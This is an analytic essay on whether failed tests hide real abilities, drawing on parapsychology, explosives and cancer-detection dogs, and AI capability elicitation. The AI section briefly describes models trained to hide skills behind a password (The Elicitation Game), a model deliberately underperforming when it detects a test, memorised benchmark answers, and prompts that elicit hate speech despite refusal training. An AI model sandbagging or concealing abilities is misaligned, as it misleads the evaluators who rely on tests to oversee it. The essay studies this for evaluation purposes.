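The second explanation is that the experimenter's own psi affects the data. Donald West and G. W. Fisk tested something close to this in 1953. Fisk usually got positive results in his experiments, while West usually got chance results. They posted sealed packs of cards to 20 people, who did not know that Fisk had prepared half the packs and West the other half. The subjects scored well above chance on Fisk's packs and at chance on West's. Personal warmth could hardly explain the difference, because neither man met the subjects.

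Each man also checked the results for the packs he had prepared. Palmer thinks the subjects may have sensed who would do the checking. A sceptic would first ask whether someone else, checking the same answers without knowing who had prepared the packs, would have counted the same number of hits.

Parker tested the second explanation on his colleagues. He gave a group of parapsychologists a questionnaire with a hidden ESP test in it, and judges separately sorted them into successful and unsuccessful experimenters. Only the successful ones showed significant psi. But Parker never formally published the study. In *Is Parapsychology's Secret, Best Kept a Secret?*, he recalls that the result seemed too good to be true and that he put it down to either luck or his own psi.

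The ordinary explanation is that some laboratories have looser controls, and a few have dishonest staff. In the 1970s an impressive series of animal experiments at Rhine's laboratory was discredited after colleagues caught the experimenter, Walter Levy, manipulating data. Further attempts there gave only inconsistent results. According to Parker's thesis, researchers who get results often think the others lack social skills, and those who don't often think their colleagues have failed to rule out errors.

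An outsider could settle part of this dispute by having successful and unsuccessful experimenters work under the same controls, with someone else holding the targets and checking the scores. The successful experimenters should continue to get positive results if their success depends on how they treat people, but not if it depends on loose controls. Believers and sceptics have run a few joint experiments of this kind.

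The idea of experimenter psi makes the outcome much harder to interpret. If the successful experimenter fails when a sceptic joins in, perhaps the sceptic's psi cancelled the effect. Palmer admits that each explanation can account for the other's evidence. For example, the people who received the sealed packs may have used their own psi to discover what result each man expected and then produced it. Rabeyron, who takes psi seriously, concludes that if experimenters can influence their data in this way, no experiment can show where an effect comes from.

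Parker's explanations of his own failures show how flexible the idea can be. He links one unsuccessful ganzfeld study to a lack of enthusiasm after the funding ended, and another to a break-up with a girlfriend. He calls these explanations anecdotal and after the fact. They could still be true, but to test them he would need to predict the next failure from his mood before looking at the scores.

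### Scores that fade or reverse

Successful subjects often score lower as testing goes on, which parapsychologists call the decline effect. Palmer lists many high scorers who lost their ability, some after a few runs and others after years. Most parapsychologists at the time blamed boredom or waning motivation. If they were right, scores should recover when experimenters make the task interesting again, which they could check without relaxing any controls.

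Chance is a simpler explanation for many declines. Suppose 1,000 people with no psi each guess through one pack of cards. About 17 of them will get ten or more hits by luck. If a researcher retests those 17, they will average about five hits. This is regression to the mean, but to the researcher it will look as if gifted people have lost their powers.

Palmer replies that the best subjects scored too highly for too long for luck to be the reason. One student averaged 6.85 hits per run over 3,659 runs, and Pavel Stepanek, a Czech library clerk, kept scoring for ten years. Palmer is right, so the question for these subjects is whether the controls were good enough. Stepanek strongly tended to base his guesses on visual cues from the envelopes that held the cards, though his scoring continued to show patterns after experimenters hid the envelopes inside larger containers.

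Psi-missing is a bolder idea, because some failures count as evidence for the ability. Like Clever Hans, a dog called Chris answered arithmetic questions, in his case by pawing his master's arm. Experimenters adapted the pawing into a code for guessing cards. Chris scored well when only his trainer, family or friends were present, but when a parapsychologist came to watch, his scores fell significantly below chance.

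Someone who suspected that the trainer was cueing the dog would expect the dog's score to fall to chance under close observation. A score well below chance is more surprising, because a subject has to avoid the right answers to get it. But if researchers treat a significant departure in either direction as a finding, about one experiment in 40 will come out significantly low by luck alone. Psi-missing is therefore most convincing when the experimenter predicts it, as Honorton did for his unfriendly group.

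### Kennedy's account of evasive psi

The strongest version of the objection is that psi itself resists testing. In the *Journal of Parapsychology*, J. E. Kennedy (2003) describes psi as capricious or actively evasive, but he prefers the word "unsustainable" because he thinks psi can be reliable for a while before it fades or changes form. He quotes the psychologist William James, who after 25 years in psychical research was tempted to think that the Creator intended the subject "to remain baffling".

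Kennedy relies partly on cases where results reversed. A teenage boy at Duke scored well in informal tests, then significantly below chance under better controls. The researcher Russell Targ and his associates tried to use psi to forecast silver prices. They got nine forecasts right in a row and made $120,000. Targ reported that they got eight out of nine right in a later attempt and eight out of nine wrong in the next. Kennedy argues that ordinary unreliability would give a mixture of successes and null results, whereas these subjects seemed to switch from scoring above chance to scoring below it.

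Kennedy also points to effects that appear where researchers weren't looking. A laboratory at Princeton reported for a decade that people could slightly influence electronic random number generators. A large replication at three laboratories found no significant effect overall. The researchers then reported unusual patterns within the data, which remained significant after they corrected for the number of analyses they had run. But the patterns differed from the earlier ones and from one laboratory to another. Kennedy suspects that psi had changed form. Researchers can also get this kind of result by searching a large set of random numbers for patterns.

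The broadest evidence is that effects decline across whole lines of research. In one review of seven series of studies, effects shrank by 90% on average after researchers published a summary of the results. Kennedy says that an ordinary effect should grow as researchers learn to control it, or stay level if they learn nothing. He thinks a steady decline suggests that something is inhibiting psi.

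This leaves out how researchers choose what to study and summarise. They are more likely to continue a line of work, or publish a summary of it, when the early results look good. Some of those results will be partly or wholly due to luck, so later ones will tend to be weaker even if nothing is inhibiting them. Kennedy's two alternatives fit an effect that researchers measured fairly from the beginning, but not one they noticed because its first results were unusually high.

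He has a better answer to the charge that psi disappears because controls improve. Methods usually get stricter over time, so a decline in results will coincide with better methods even if they didn't cause it. He also gives examples in which controls did not improve. Scores declined in a project that used ESP to look for land mines, though the method stayed the same. The unsuccessful Princeton replication used a random number generator with fewer safeguards than those in many earlier experiments. These cases show that better controls can't explain every decline, but regression to the mean could still produce one when controls stay the same.

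Kennedy considers several possible causes. He thinks one of the most testable is that people all over the world influence psi experiments with their own psi, with believers and sceptics pushing the results in opposite directions. Since parapsychologists traditionally assume that distance and time don't limit psi, anyone who hears about an experiment and cares about it might affect the outcome. On this account, the effect fades as an experiment becomes famous because more opponents learn of it.

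This idea predicts that results should last longer when fewer people know about them, which researchers could test by keeping some experiments secret and publicising others. They could also compare studies announced together with studies announced one at a time. Kennedy suggests trying to reverse a decline by restricting information and perhaps loosening the methods as the research goes on. Loosening the methods would spoil the test, since higher scores could then come from ordinary errors.

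By Kennedy's reasoning, psychics would do best if they tested themselves and were sure that nobody else would ever hear of a success. Such an experiment could never persuade anyone else. If time does not limit psi, future readers could affect even a secret trial that researchers later published, so a failure would be no reason to give up the theory.

Kennedy doubts this model is right. He thinks it more likely that some higher consciousness guides psi, perhaps to give people a sense of mystery and wonder. He suggests looking for rules about when psi works and when it becomes evasive, and for any consistent purpose beyond creating wonder. A definite rule would make the idea testable. Without one, hits, misses, chance scores and odd patterns in the data can all fit it, which is why critics such as the psychologist James Alcock call claims of this kind unfalsifiable.

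Rabeyron offers the related explanation that psi depends on novelty. He compares repeating an experiment to a comedian telling the same joke twice. Researchers could test this by repeating an experiment with people who had never heard of it, but they would have to decide beforehand whether the experiment must be new to the subjects, the experimenters or everyone.

The lack of practical uses raises the same problem. Kennedy observes that even slightly reliable psi would be worth a great deal of money, yet entrepreneurs do not fund the field with profits from psi. He regards this as some of the clearest evidence that psi is unsustainable, but it is equally what one would expect if psi did not exist.

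## The case made by dog handlers

Unlike psi, dogs' ability to find the odours they are trained on is not in dispute. Armies, police forces and private security firms use dogs to find explosives, and in the United States dogs are one of the main ways of screening air cargo. The argument is about how well particular teams of dog and handler do in double-blind tests.

Handlers decide where the dog searches and for how long. They watch for its alert, a trained response such as sitting, and for smaller changes in behaviour that often come before it. Lazarowski and colleagues say that in real operations one of these smaller changes is typically enough to prompt a response to a threat. Because handlers make these judgements, their expectations could affect the result. UC Davis (2011) reported that teams gave false alerts particularly when the handler believed there was a scent. According to KUNR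 (2017), many handlers don't like hearing that they might be cueing their dogs, and some don't think it is possible.

### Complaints about the test

Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026, *Insights from the field*) interviewed handlers of explosives dogs between searches at a field trial of an American certification standard. The trial was single-blind, so the handlers' complaints are about testing in general, not only double-blind tests.

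Some complaints concerned the handler's mood. One handler said that if you get frustrated, "the dog now becomes frustrated because he can sense that you're frustrated." Another said that a gun fires the same whoever holds it, but a dog on loan to another handler won't give 100%, because the work depends on an emotional connection.

Other objections concerned the layout. In one part of the trial, the dogs searched a line of cardboard boxes three feet apart. The boxes moved when dogs pushed against them, and handlers lost track of which ones they had already checked. Handlers from some government agencies were used to a few containers set far apart, sometimes in different rooms. Handlers also worried that earlier dogs had left distracting smells behind.

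Some dogs alerted to harmless items that were new to them. Their handlers thought the dogs had learned that alerting to anything unusual in a test was likely to earn a reward. They may well be right, but this is still a fault in the training, because a dog that alerts to anything unfamiliar in a test will also alert to strangers' luggage in a station.

Unfamiliar packaging can hide a dog's ability to detect a smell. In *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues (2026) gave 13 certified teams ten taped parcels to search, one containing the explosive C4 and another TNT. The teams found only 27% of the explosives. Yet every team found C4 when it was in a box with holes in the lid, so the dogs recognised its smell. Odour leaks from a taped parcel mainly at the seams and corners, and many dogs only skimmed the top.

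After less than half an hour of training per dog, the teams found 61% of the targets in a second test. The handlers were blinded in both tests, so blinding can't explain the earlier failures. The training may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers had no untrained group for comparison and the dogs also had extra practice with TNT. False alerts also increased. Still, the experiment supports the handlers' claim that an unfamiliar format can make a capable dog look incapable. It also shows a gap that matters at work, where parcels are usually taped.

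Many of the handlers in Sucher's interviews welcomed testing as a chance to find weaknesses before they mattered, and one said it was better to make mistakes in a test than in the field.

### Working with a stranger

The claim that a handler's bond with a dog can't be transferred to someone else has experimental support. Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018), in *You Are Not My Handler!*, tested nine dogs with two women of similar build and experience. One had trained the dogs for three months, while the other read notes about each dog, met them when testing began and had about half an hour to practise. The dogs walked along lines of bricks and had to pick out tiger droppings from those of cows and a small marsupial. Neither woman knew where the tiger droppings were.

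The dogs found 85.4% of the targets with the familiar handler and 47.9% with the unfamiliar one. They rarely alerted to the wrong sample with either woman. With the unfamiliar handler, they spent significantly more time distracted and lowered their tails more, which the researchers counted as a sign of stress. The more distracted a dog was, the fewer targets it tended to find. Three dogs never alerted to a target with the unfamiliar handler, while another three found every target with both women.

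The experiment had only two handlers, so it can't separate the effect of familiarity from other differences between them, such as skill. The dogs were also not professionals. But the drop was large, and it fits older research on mine-detecting dogs, in which changing handlers always lowered the percentage of correct detections (cited in Avital, 2015, *Handler-Dog interface*).

This is a good reason not to test a dog with a stranger, but it doesn't explain why a dog would fail a blind test with its usual handler. Neither woman knew the answers, and the dogs still found most of the targets for the one familiar to them.

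### The handler's nerves

A dog may well notice that its handler is upset. Avital, a neuroscientist at the Technion in Israel, reports that ten young Belgian shepherds became more active when their handlers stood nearby. The pups whose handlers startled more strongly at a loud noise also tended to rear up more. Handler and pup may have been exciting each other, and a sample of ten pairs is too small to be conclusive. Dogs might even smell a handler's stress. *The odour of an unfamiliar stressed or relaxed person* (2024) describes an experiment suggesting that the scent of a stressed stranger can affect how dogs learn.

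The handlers' objection also requires that stress makes the dog worse at finding the target. In 2014 Salman Zubedat, Avital and their colleagues tested this with five explosives dogs in the Israeli Air Force. Dog Law Reporter's *Bomb Dogs Work Faster When Handlers Are Distracted* (2014) describes how they upset the handlers. Before some searches, a commander told the handler something alarming, for example that he faced a military investigation, and ordered him to keep it secret. During other searches, commanders and others watched the handler, pointed at him and pretended to take notes. The handlers did not know where the explosives were.

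Contrary to what handlers describe, the dogs found the explosives faster when their handlers were under stress, and fastest after the alarming conversation. That conversation also made the handlers jumpier and less attentive. The researchers suggested that distracted handlers controlled the leash less, which let the dogs do what they had learned. Avital adds that in another comparison, nine dogs found their targets faster off the leash than on it.

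The dogs in the stress experiment never missed an explosive or gave a false alert, so the researchers could compare only their speed and activity. On a harder search, a distracted handler might lead the dog past a target or misread its behaviour. The explosives also stayed in the same places throughout, but the researchers varied the order of the conditions, which should have limited the effect. Even so, having officials watch and take notes, much as in a certification test, did not slow the dogs down.

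Other evidence supports the handlers. Lazarowski and colleagues cite a study by Tadeusz Jezierski's team in which dogs took longer and gave more false alarms in formal certification tests than in informal ones. Jezierski's team attributed this to the handlers' anxiety. Formal and informal tests may differ in other ways, but it is plausible that a handler's nerves sometimes help a dog's search and sometimes harm it.

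Nerves are a weaker explanation when a team does well in a single-blind test and badly in a double-blind one. Both tests can be formal and intimidating, and they differ mainly in whether the evaluator knows the answer. Behaviorist Book Club's *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing* summarises research in which pass rates fell when evaluators no longer knew the answer, though the 20 handlers who answered a follow-up survey generally viewed double-blind tests favourably. An evaluator who knows the answer can cue the team, but can also legitimately tell the handler at once that the dog is right.

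### When to reward the dog

Dogs learn from prompt rewards, and Weiman (2026) argues in *The Double Blind Training Trap* that this makes double-blind training useless. Weiman, a retired police dog trainer, doesn't object to double-blind testing. But if neither the trainer nor the handler knows where the target is in training, which Weiman calls "shared ignorance", they can't tell whether an alert was correct or why the dog missed something, so they can't reward or correct the dog in time.

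The problem also affects tests. If nobody can confirm an alert, the handler can reward every alert, which may encourage false ones, or reward none, which may make the dog lose interest. *Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection* describes a double-blind test in which a Labrador had to pick a prostate cancer patient's urine sample out of four. The handler rewarded the dog whichever sample it chose.

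But the person who knows the answer doesn't have to be in the room. Lazarowski and colleagues describe tests in which the handler calls out the dog's choice and someone out of sight confirms it. In other tests, the handler presses a key and software reveals the answer. Both methods delay the reward slightly, but trainers can get a dog used to the delay beforehand.

A computer can make double-blind training possible. In *Development of an automated human scent olfactometer*, researchers trained dogs to find human scent using a machine that recorded each dog's first response. If that response was wrong, the dog could keep searching until it found the right answer. Weiman's argument holds for training in which nobody can find out the answer until later, but double-blind conditions don't require that delay.

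Testers can also mix in trials that allow a prompt reward. *Exploring canine's olfactive threshold in artificial urine* describes sessions that alternated between double-blind lines of samples and lines for which an operator in the next building knew the answer. The operator signalled through a window when the dog was right.

### Dogs that screen for lung cancer

In *Canine scent detection for the diagnosis of lung cancer*, Hackner, Errhalt and colleagues (2016) partly attributed a disappointing result to a shortage of rewards for the dogs. They collected breath samples from 122 smokers and former smokers, 29 of whom had untreated lung cancer. Earlier studies had usually offered dogs one cancer sample in every five. To make the test more like real screening, they offered a random number of cancer samples, from none to five, under double-blind conditions.

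Hadley (2016), in *Dogs detecting cancer*, reports that six dogs trained for six months correctly classified 78.6% of the cancer samples but only 34.4% of the healthy ones, which means they also responded to about 66% of the healthy samples. The dogs were right 84.0% of the time when they indicated no cancer and 30.9% of the time when they indicated cancer. Because about a quarter of the volunteers had cancer, a positive response was not very informative.

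Hackner's team thought one main reason for the dogs' poor results might be the stress on dogs and handlers from the lack of positive responses. Hackner told Hadley that the dogs' noses were probably not the problem, since dogs have proved themselves in tracking, bomb detection and rescue work. But success at those tasks doesn't show that lung cancer has a smell that dogs can pick out in a smoker's breath.

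The random number of cancer samples also made the task harder. A dog can compare all five samples and choose the most suspicious if there is always one cancer sample in the line, but if there may be none or several, it has to judge each sample separately. Its accuracy could then fall even if it isn't stressed. Researchers could test Hackner's explanation by keeping the number random while someone out of sight promptly confirms correct choices. If missing rewards caused the errors, the dogs should improve.

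Dogs sometimes do well under double-blind conditions. In *Accuracy of Canine Scent Detection of Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer*, three dogs correctly identified 96.7% of cancer samples and 97.5% of healthy ones. That study used blood serum, which may be easier for dogs to classify than breath, so it doesn't show that Hackner was wrong about his dogs.

For some scent work, the ability itself is still in doubt. Mantrailing dogs sniff an article of clothing and then follow that person's trail. Volmary (2026), in *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions*, tested 70 of them at crossings where four people had walked off in different directions. The dogs made the right decision in 18% of 94 trials, when chance would give 20%. Volmary stresses that this result doesn't apply to detection dogs in general. But it shows why someone defending a particular team can't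 rely on dogs' good noses.

### Real searches are double-blind

Even if Hackner was right about the stress, a screening clinic would have the same problem. Most people screened would be healthy, and nobody would know straight away whether the dog was right. The clinic could add samples from known patients so that the dogs earned some rewards, but the dogs would still face long runs of healthy samples.

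Police and military searches resemble double-blind tests. Fred Helfers, a veteran police dog handler, designed a test in which dice decide where to hide drugs, so that it is double-blind and, as he told Kaste (2017), "just like it is in real life". Sometimes the dice leave several searches in a row with nothing to find. Some new teams failed such a sequence because the handlers couldn't stop expecting drugs. Helfers said they "overworked" the search instead of going round the car once or twice and trusting the dog. One explosives handler told Sucher's team about searching some 500 cars without a find, so a run of empty cars can be realistic even if handlers might think it unfair.

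A blind test can therefore be fair to the team even if it underrates the dog. The dog may have an ability that a different handler or better training would bring out, and its handler can reasonably ask for both. But a team that finds explosives only when someone present knows where they are can't do its job.

Handlers could still argue that they are calmer at work than in an examination, so a test underestimates them. But tests are in some ways easier than real searches. Several handlers told Sucher's team that the trial was too short to test a dog's stamina. Many thought their dogs did better on the second day, once they knew the place, but admitted that real searches often happen somewhere unfamiliar.

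Some handlers say such tests are too hard. Latimer replies in *Double blind* that 75% to 85% of teams pass, and that dogs which succeed in the field usually pass too. Latimer founded an organisation that runs these tests, so this is not a neutral opinion. It is also hard to know which dogs succeed in the field, because a team may never learn about the targets it missed.

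## The argument in AI that failures reflect poor elicitation

The trial with taped parcels showed that a capable dog can fail because the test format is unfamiliar. AI researchers similarly blame some test failures by language models, the programs behind chatbots, on poor elicitation, such as a badly worded prompt or a missing tool.

This version of the suppression objection is easier to check than the others because a tester can put the same question to the same model a thousand times, changing one condition at a time, without fatigue or nerves affecting the results. Most of these tests are already blind, since the tester gives the model the question but not the answer. The argument is therefore about the other test conditions.

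### Why one model gets different scores

A language model calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. Another program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The numbers inside the model, called its parameters, stay the same from one question to the next. But the answer also depends on the text so far and on how the surrounding program uses the model, and testers control both.

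The simplest thing to change is the prompt's wording. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains how the research group runs a programming test built from 500 real problems in Python software. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and has to fix it. Epoch AI's prompt tells the model not to modify the project's own tests, because the grader will use them. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly tidy up the code, rename something in the process and fail.

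A tester can also put a few solved examples before the question. Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. Given only a review, a model might summarise it or reply to it, but after three labelled reviews it is much more likely to produce a label. The examples may only clarify the task, but they can also contain hints.

A model often does better on a problem with several steps if it can write them out. Each step becomes part of the text it works from, much as a person uses paper for long division. A few years ago, testers could raise scores just by asking for the steps. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without being asked, so testers now mostly have to decide how much text to allow.

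Tools also affect how well a model performs. A model that can run commands can try out a repair, read the error message and try again. For this it needs a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, along with the environment in which the code runs and the limits on text. When it retested important models, their scores improved significantly. Epoch AI made all three changes together, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

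Testers can also allow repeated attempts. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so a model may fail a question once and get it right the next time. If its chance of success is *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 5% chance on each attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

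*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this chance of success to define capability. It sets one threshold close to zero, below which success is effectively impossible, and a higher one above which the model reliably solves the task. The higher threshold keeps a lucky guess from counting as a stable capability. A model between the two thresholds may still be useful to someone who can recognise the right answer among 20, although that person may be contributing knowledge the model lacks.

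Finally, researchers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. This changes its parameters, so strictly speaking they are testing a different model. If the model succeeds after a tiny amount of training, it probably had most of the ability already, but a lot of training may have taught it the ability.

### What a success or a failure shows

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A failure shows only that the attempt did not elicit the capability, and they say evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance.

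Their main example is a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, software faults in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. For Project Naptime, researchers at Google then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The model is long out of date, but the case is still a good one because the researchers ran a better test rather than just saying that the first was unfair.

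Barnett and Thiergart slightly overstate the contrast between success and failure. They say that completing a task conclusively establishes the capability, but a model may have seen the answer during training. They are right that one failure with one prompt means little. But failure is much stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if several competent teams have tried good tools, many attempts and some fine-tuning, because a real ability would probably have appeared by then.

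*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because the model may have produced an unlucky answer, the question's wording may have been ambiguous, or the grading program may have misread the reply. It therefore looks for stable patterns across groups of similar questions.

Researchers disagree about how much unelicited ability current models have. Companies now train models heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming, and this training probably brings out much of the models' ability at these tasks. Models have had less of this training on messier jobs, such as running a shop, so poor elicitation is a more plausible explanation for failure at those jobs, though they may also just be harder.

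### Firestone's fair comparisons

Psychologists have long had to separate competence from performance in subjects that can't explain themselves. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Their poor hand control hides what they know. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should take the same care with machines.

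The argument accepts that some failures reflect a real lack of ability. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this result makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

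Firestone drew three rules from experiments on programs that recognise images. One is to give machines human limits. Very small changes to a photograph can make a program call an orange a power drill, and some researchers concluded that such programs process images quite differently from people. But people often can't see the changes. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of the programs, then looked for changes that would still make them mistake a cat for a dog. The altered cats looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them only briefly called them dogs.

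Another rule is to give people the same limits as machines. Programs that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently called some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". These answers seemed absurd, but the programs couldn't answer that a pattern merely looked a bit like a crossword. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same patterns and a few of the same labels, people agreed with the programs more often than chance.

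A fair test of people and programs sometimes has to use different material for each. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy plunges when the piece gets too small. The accuracy of programs declined gradually, which looked like a basic difference, but the researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose pieces by testing a program, its accuracy plunged as well.

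One failure survived this kind of scrutiny. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Poor visual acuity couldn't explain the gap, and neither could the choice of labels, because people and networks had the same two. The task also didn't seem specially suited to people, since ducklings and insects can do similar ones. Firestone concluded that these networks really did differ from people, but allowed that another test might show otherwise.

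Those networks are old and of one particular type, so the result is weak evidence about today's models. A defender should still, as Firestone asks, name the obstacle and then find out what happens without it.

But it can be hard to decide what counts as an obstacle. Many image networks labeled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant" because they relied on texture. After Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture was no guide, the networks labeled that kind of image "cat". Firestone takes this to mean that the networks could always have used shape but had never needed to. They may equally have learned something new from the training, whereas the babies stared without being taught.

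### What it means for a model to have a capability

If testers may change the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, they need to define what counts as having the capability. A natural definition is that a model can do something if it does it reliably under at least one set of conditions. This allows for poor elicitation, since failure in one setting doesn't rule out success in another.

Crediting a model with an ability whenever some prompt gets correct answers from it is too generous. A tester could tell a model to answer 57 to everything and then ask for the sum of 23 and 34. The model would be right every time without doing any addition. A model that had memorised a test's answers would also pass.

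Philosophers have often explained human ability by saying that someone can do a thing if she would do it were she to try. On a similar account, a model has a capability if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" to do the task. A model tries, in this sense, when doing the task is the best explanation of its output, and this needn't involve any wish or intention.

Testers can check whether a model is adding by changing the question. If it is, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that has been told to say 57 fails because it says 57 whatever the numbers are.

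The conditional also explains refusals. Developers train models not to write hate speech, for example, but users can sometimes still elicit it with an unusual prompt. On this account, the training mostly made the model try less often, without making it less able to succeed when it does try. This is a clear form of the suppression objection, since it counts a failure against the ability only if the model was attempting the task.

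Suppose the training works so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can do something that nothing could make it do. One repair is to require that some action open to the model would lead to success. An action is open to a text-only model to the extent that the model is likely to write the words that would carry it out.

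The bigger practical risk is that a defender will explain away every failure by saying that the model wasn't trying. Testers can guard against this by deciding beforehand what counts as an attempt and applying the same check to right and wrong answers. If most answers fail the check, the few that remain are weak evidence about what the model can do.

### When the marking is wrong

Sometimes a model does the task correctly but the benchmark marks it wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the programming benchmark that Epoch AI also runs. For each problem, the model has to pass a set of tests that it never sees. Some check that the repair works, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

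OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate may well be lower among the other 362 problems, since a fault that makes a problem nearly impossible is one reason a model might fail it.

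The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one case, the hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but that name did not appear in the problem description. A model could write a good fix and still fail because its function had a different name. Another 18.8% of the problems had tests for work that was not in the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

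The same audit found that scores could also be too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including one whose hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software had added this setting in about that version, which evidently came from its training. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their official solutions.

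Passing a test doesn't guarantee good work either. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three of the software projects to review repairs that the automatic grader had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. OpenAI's audit could not have found this kind of error, because it looked only at problems that a model often failed. Rechecking only the failures tends to raise the score.

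OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less evidence that models already knew the answers. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, a later audit found serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems, again including overly strict tests and requirements missing from the prompt.

Physics tests have also had faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded models' answers found broken evaluations and near-maximum scores on leading tests.

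When a test rejects a correct answer, the model has already shown the ability, so no better prompt is needed to elicit it. This form of the complaint is the easiest to settle because an expert can check the disputed answer without guessing how the model might have done on another attempt.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A well-known argument about faulty tests began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave four kinds of puzzle, in gradually harder versions, to models that reason at length before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

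The models handled small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room to write more. Even giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse. The Apple researchers thought the results pointed to basic limits in how these models reason.

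Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude as a co-author. Lawsen objected that the models had to write out every move, and that some had cut their lists short because the lists were getting too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, models could write one. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the puzzles the models had failed were impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, and there is no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three.

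Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles. The complaint about length is weaker, because eight disks take only 255 moves, which fits comfortably within the models' limits. Writing the program is also a different task, because the solution is a standard programming exercise that a model could remember without being able to follow it through hundreds of moves.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested both complaints in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published that July. When they left out the impossible river crossings, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. For the Tower of Hanoi, they let models work in stages to keep each answer short, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. The objection therefore held for the river crossings but largely failed for the Tower of Hanoi.

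In November 2025 another team used language models to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The team supplied the strategy, asked for only one move per request and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The models could make individual moves very reliably, but the researchers' program organised the work, so the result doesn't show that a single model could have kept track of the whole puzzle by itself.

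### Testing the methods on a known ability

When a model fails, testers usually don't know whether it has the ability. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, avoided this problem by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They could then leave the password out, try to recover the ability by other means and compare the result with the known ability. They trained some of the models with an existing method and others with a new one designed to hide the ability more securely.

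On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual ability of both kinds of model, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. Code-writing ability was harder to recover, and in the more securely locked models only fine-tuning brought it out. Combining techniques seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

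Someone who had tried only prompts on those coding tasks would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't write the code. This is good evidence that a serious attempt to elicit an ability can miss it. But the researchers had deliberately hidden this ability, and one that is merely hard to prompt may be easier to find. The experiment also doesn't show how often ordinary failures hide an ability. A model might also underperform on purpose if it can tell it is being tested.

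Fine-tuning also has limits. Barnett and Thiergart point out that it requires training examples, and nobody has examples of skills that go beyond what people can do. For instance, a model might be able to find a type of security fault that no human has discovered.

Testers have so many methods to choose from that they can easily stop too early or report only what worked. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes a checklist for its own researchers in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers first establish a baseline so they can tell how much a new technique adds. They also choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They have to keep answers from leaking into the material they use to improve the prompts or the model, and to allow for differences between that material and the final test.

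Researchers following the checklist then look for gross failures and fix them, make sure the model is using its tools properly and try the prompting methods that might help. They may also have the model produce several answers and choose the best, or have several copies of it criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power.

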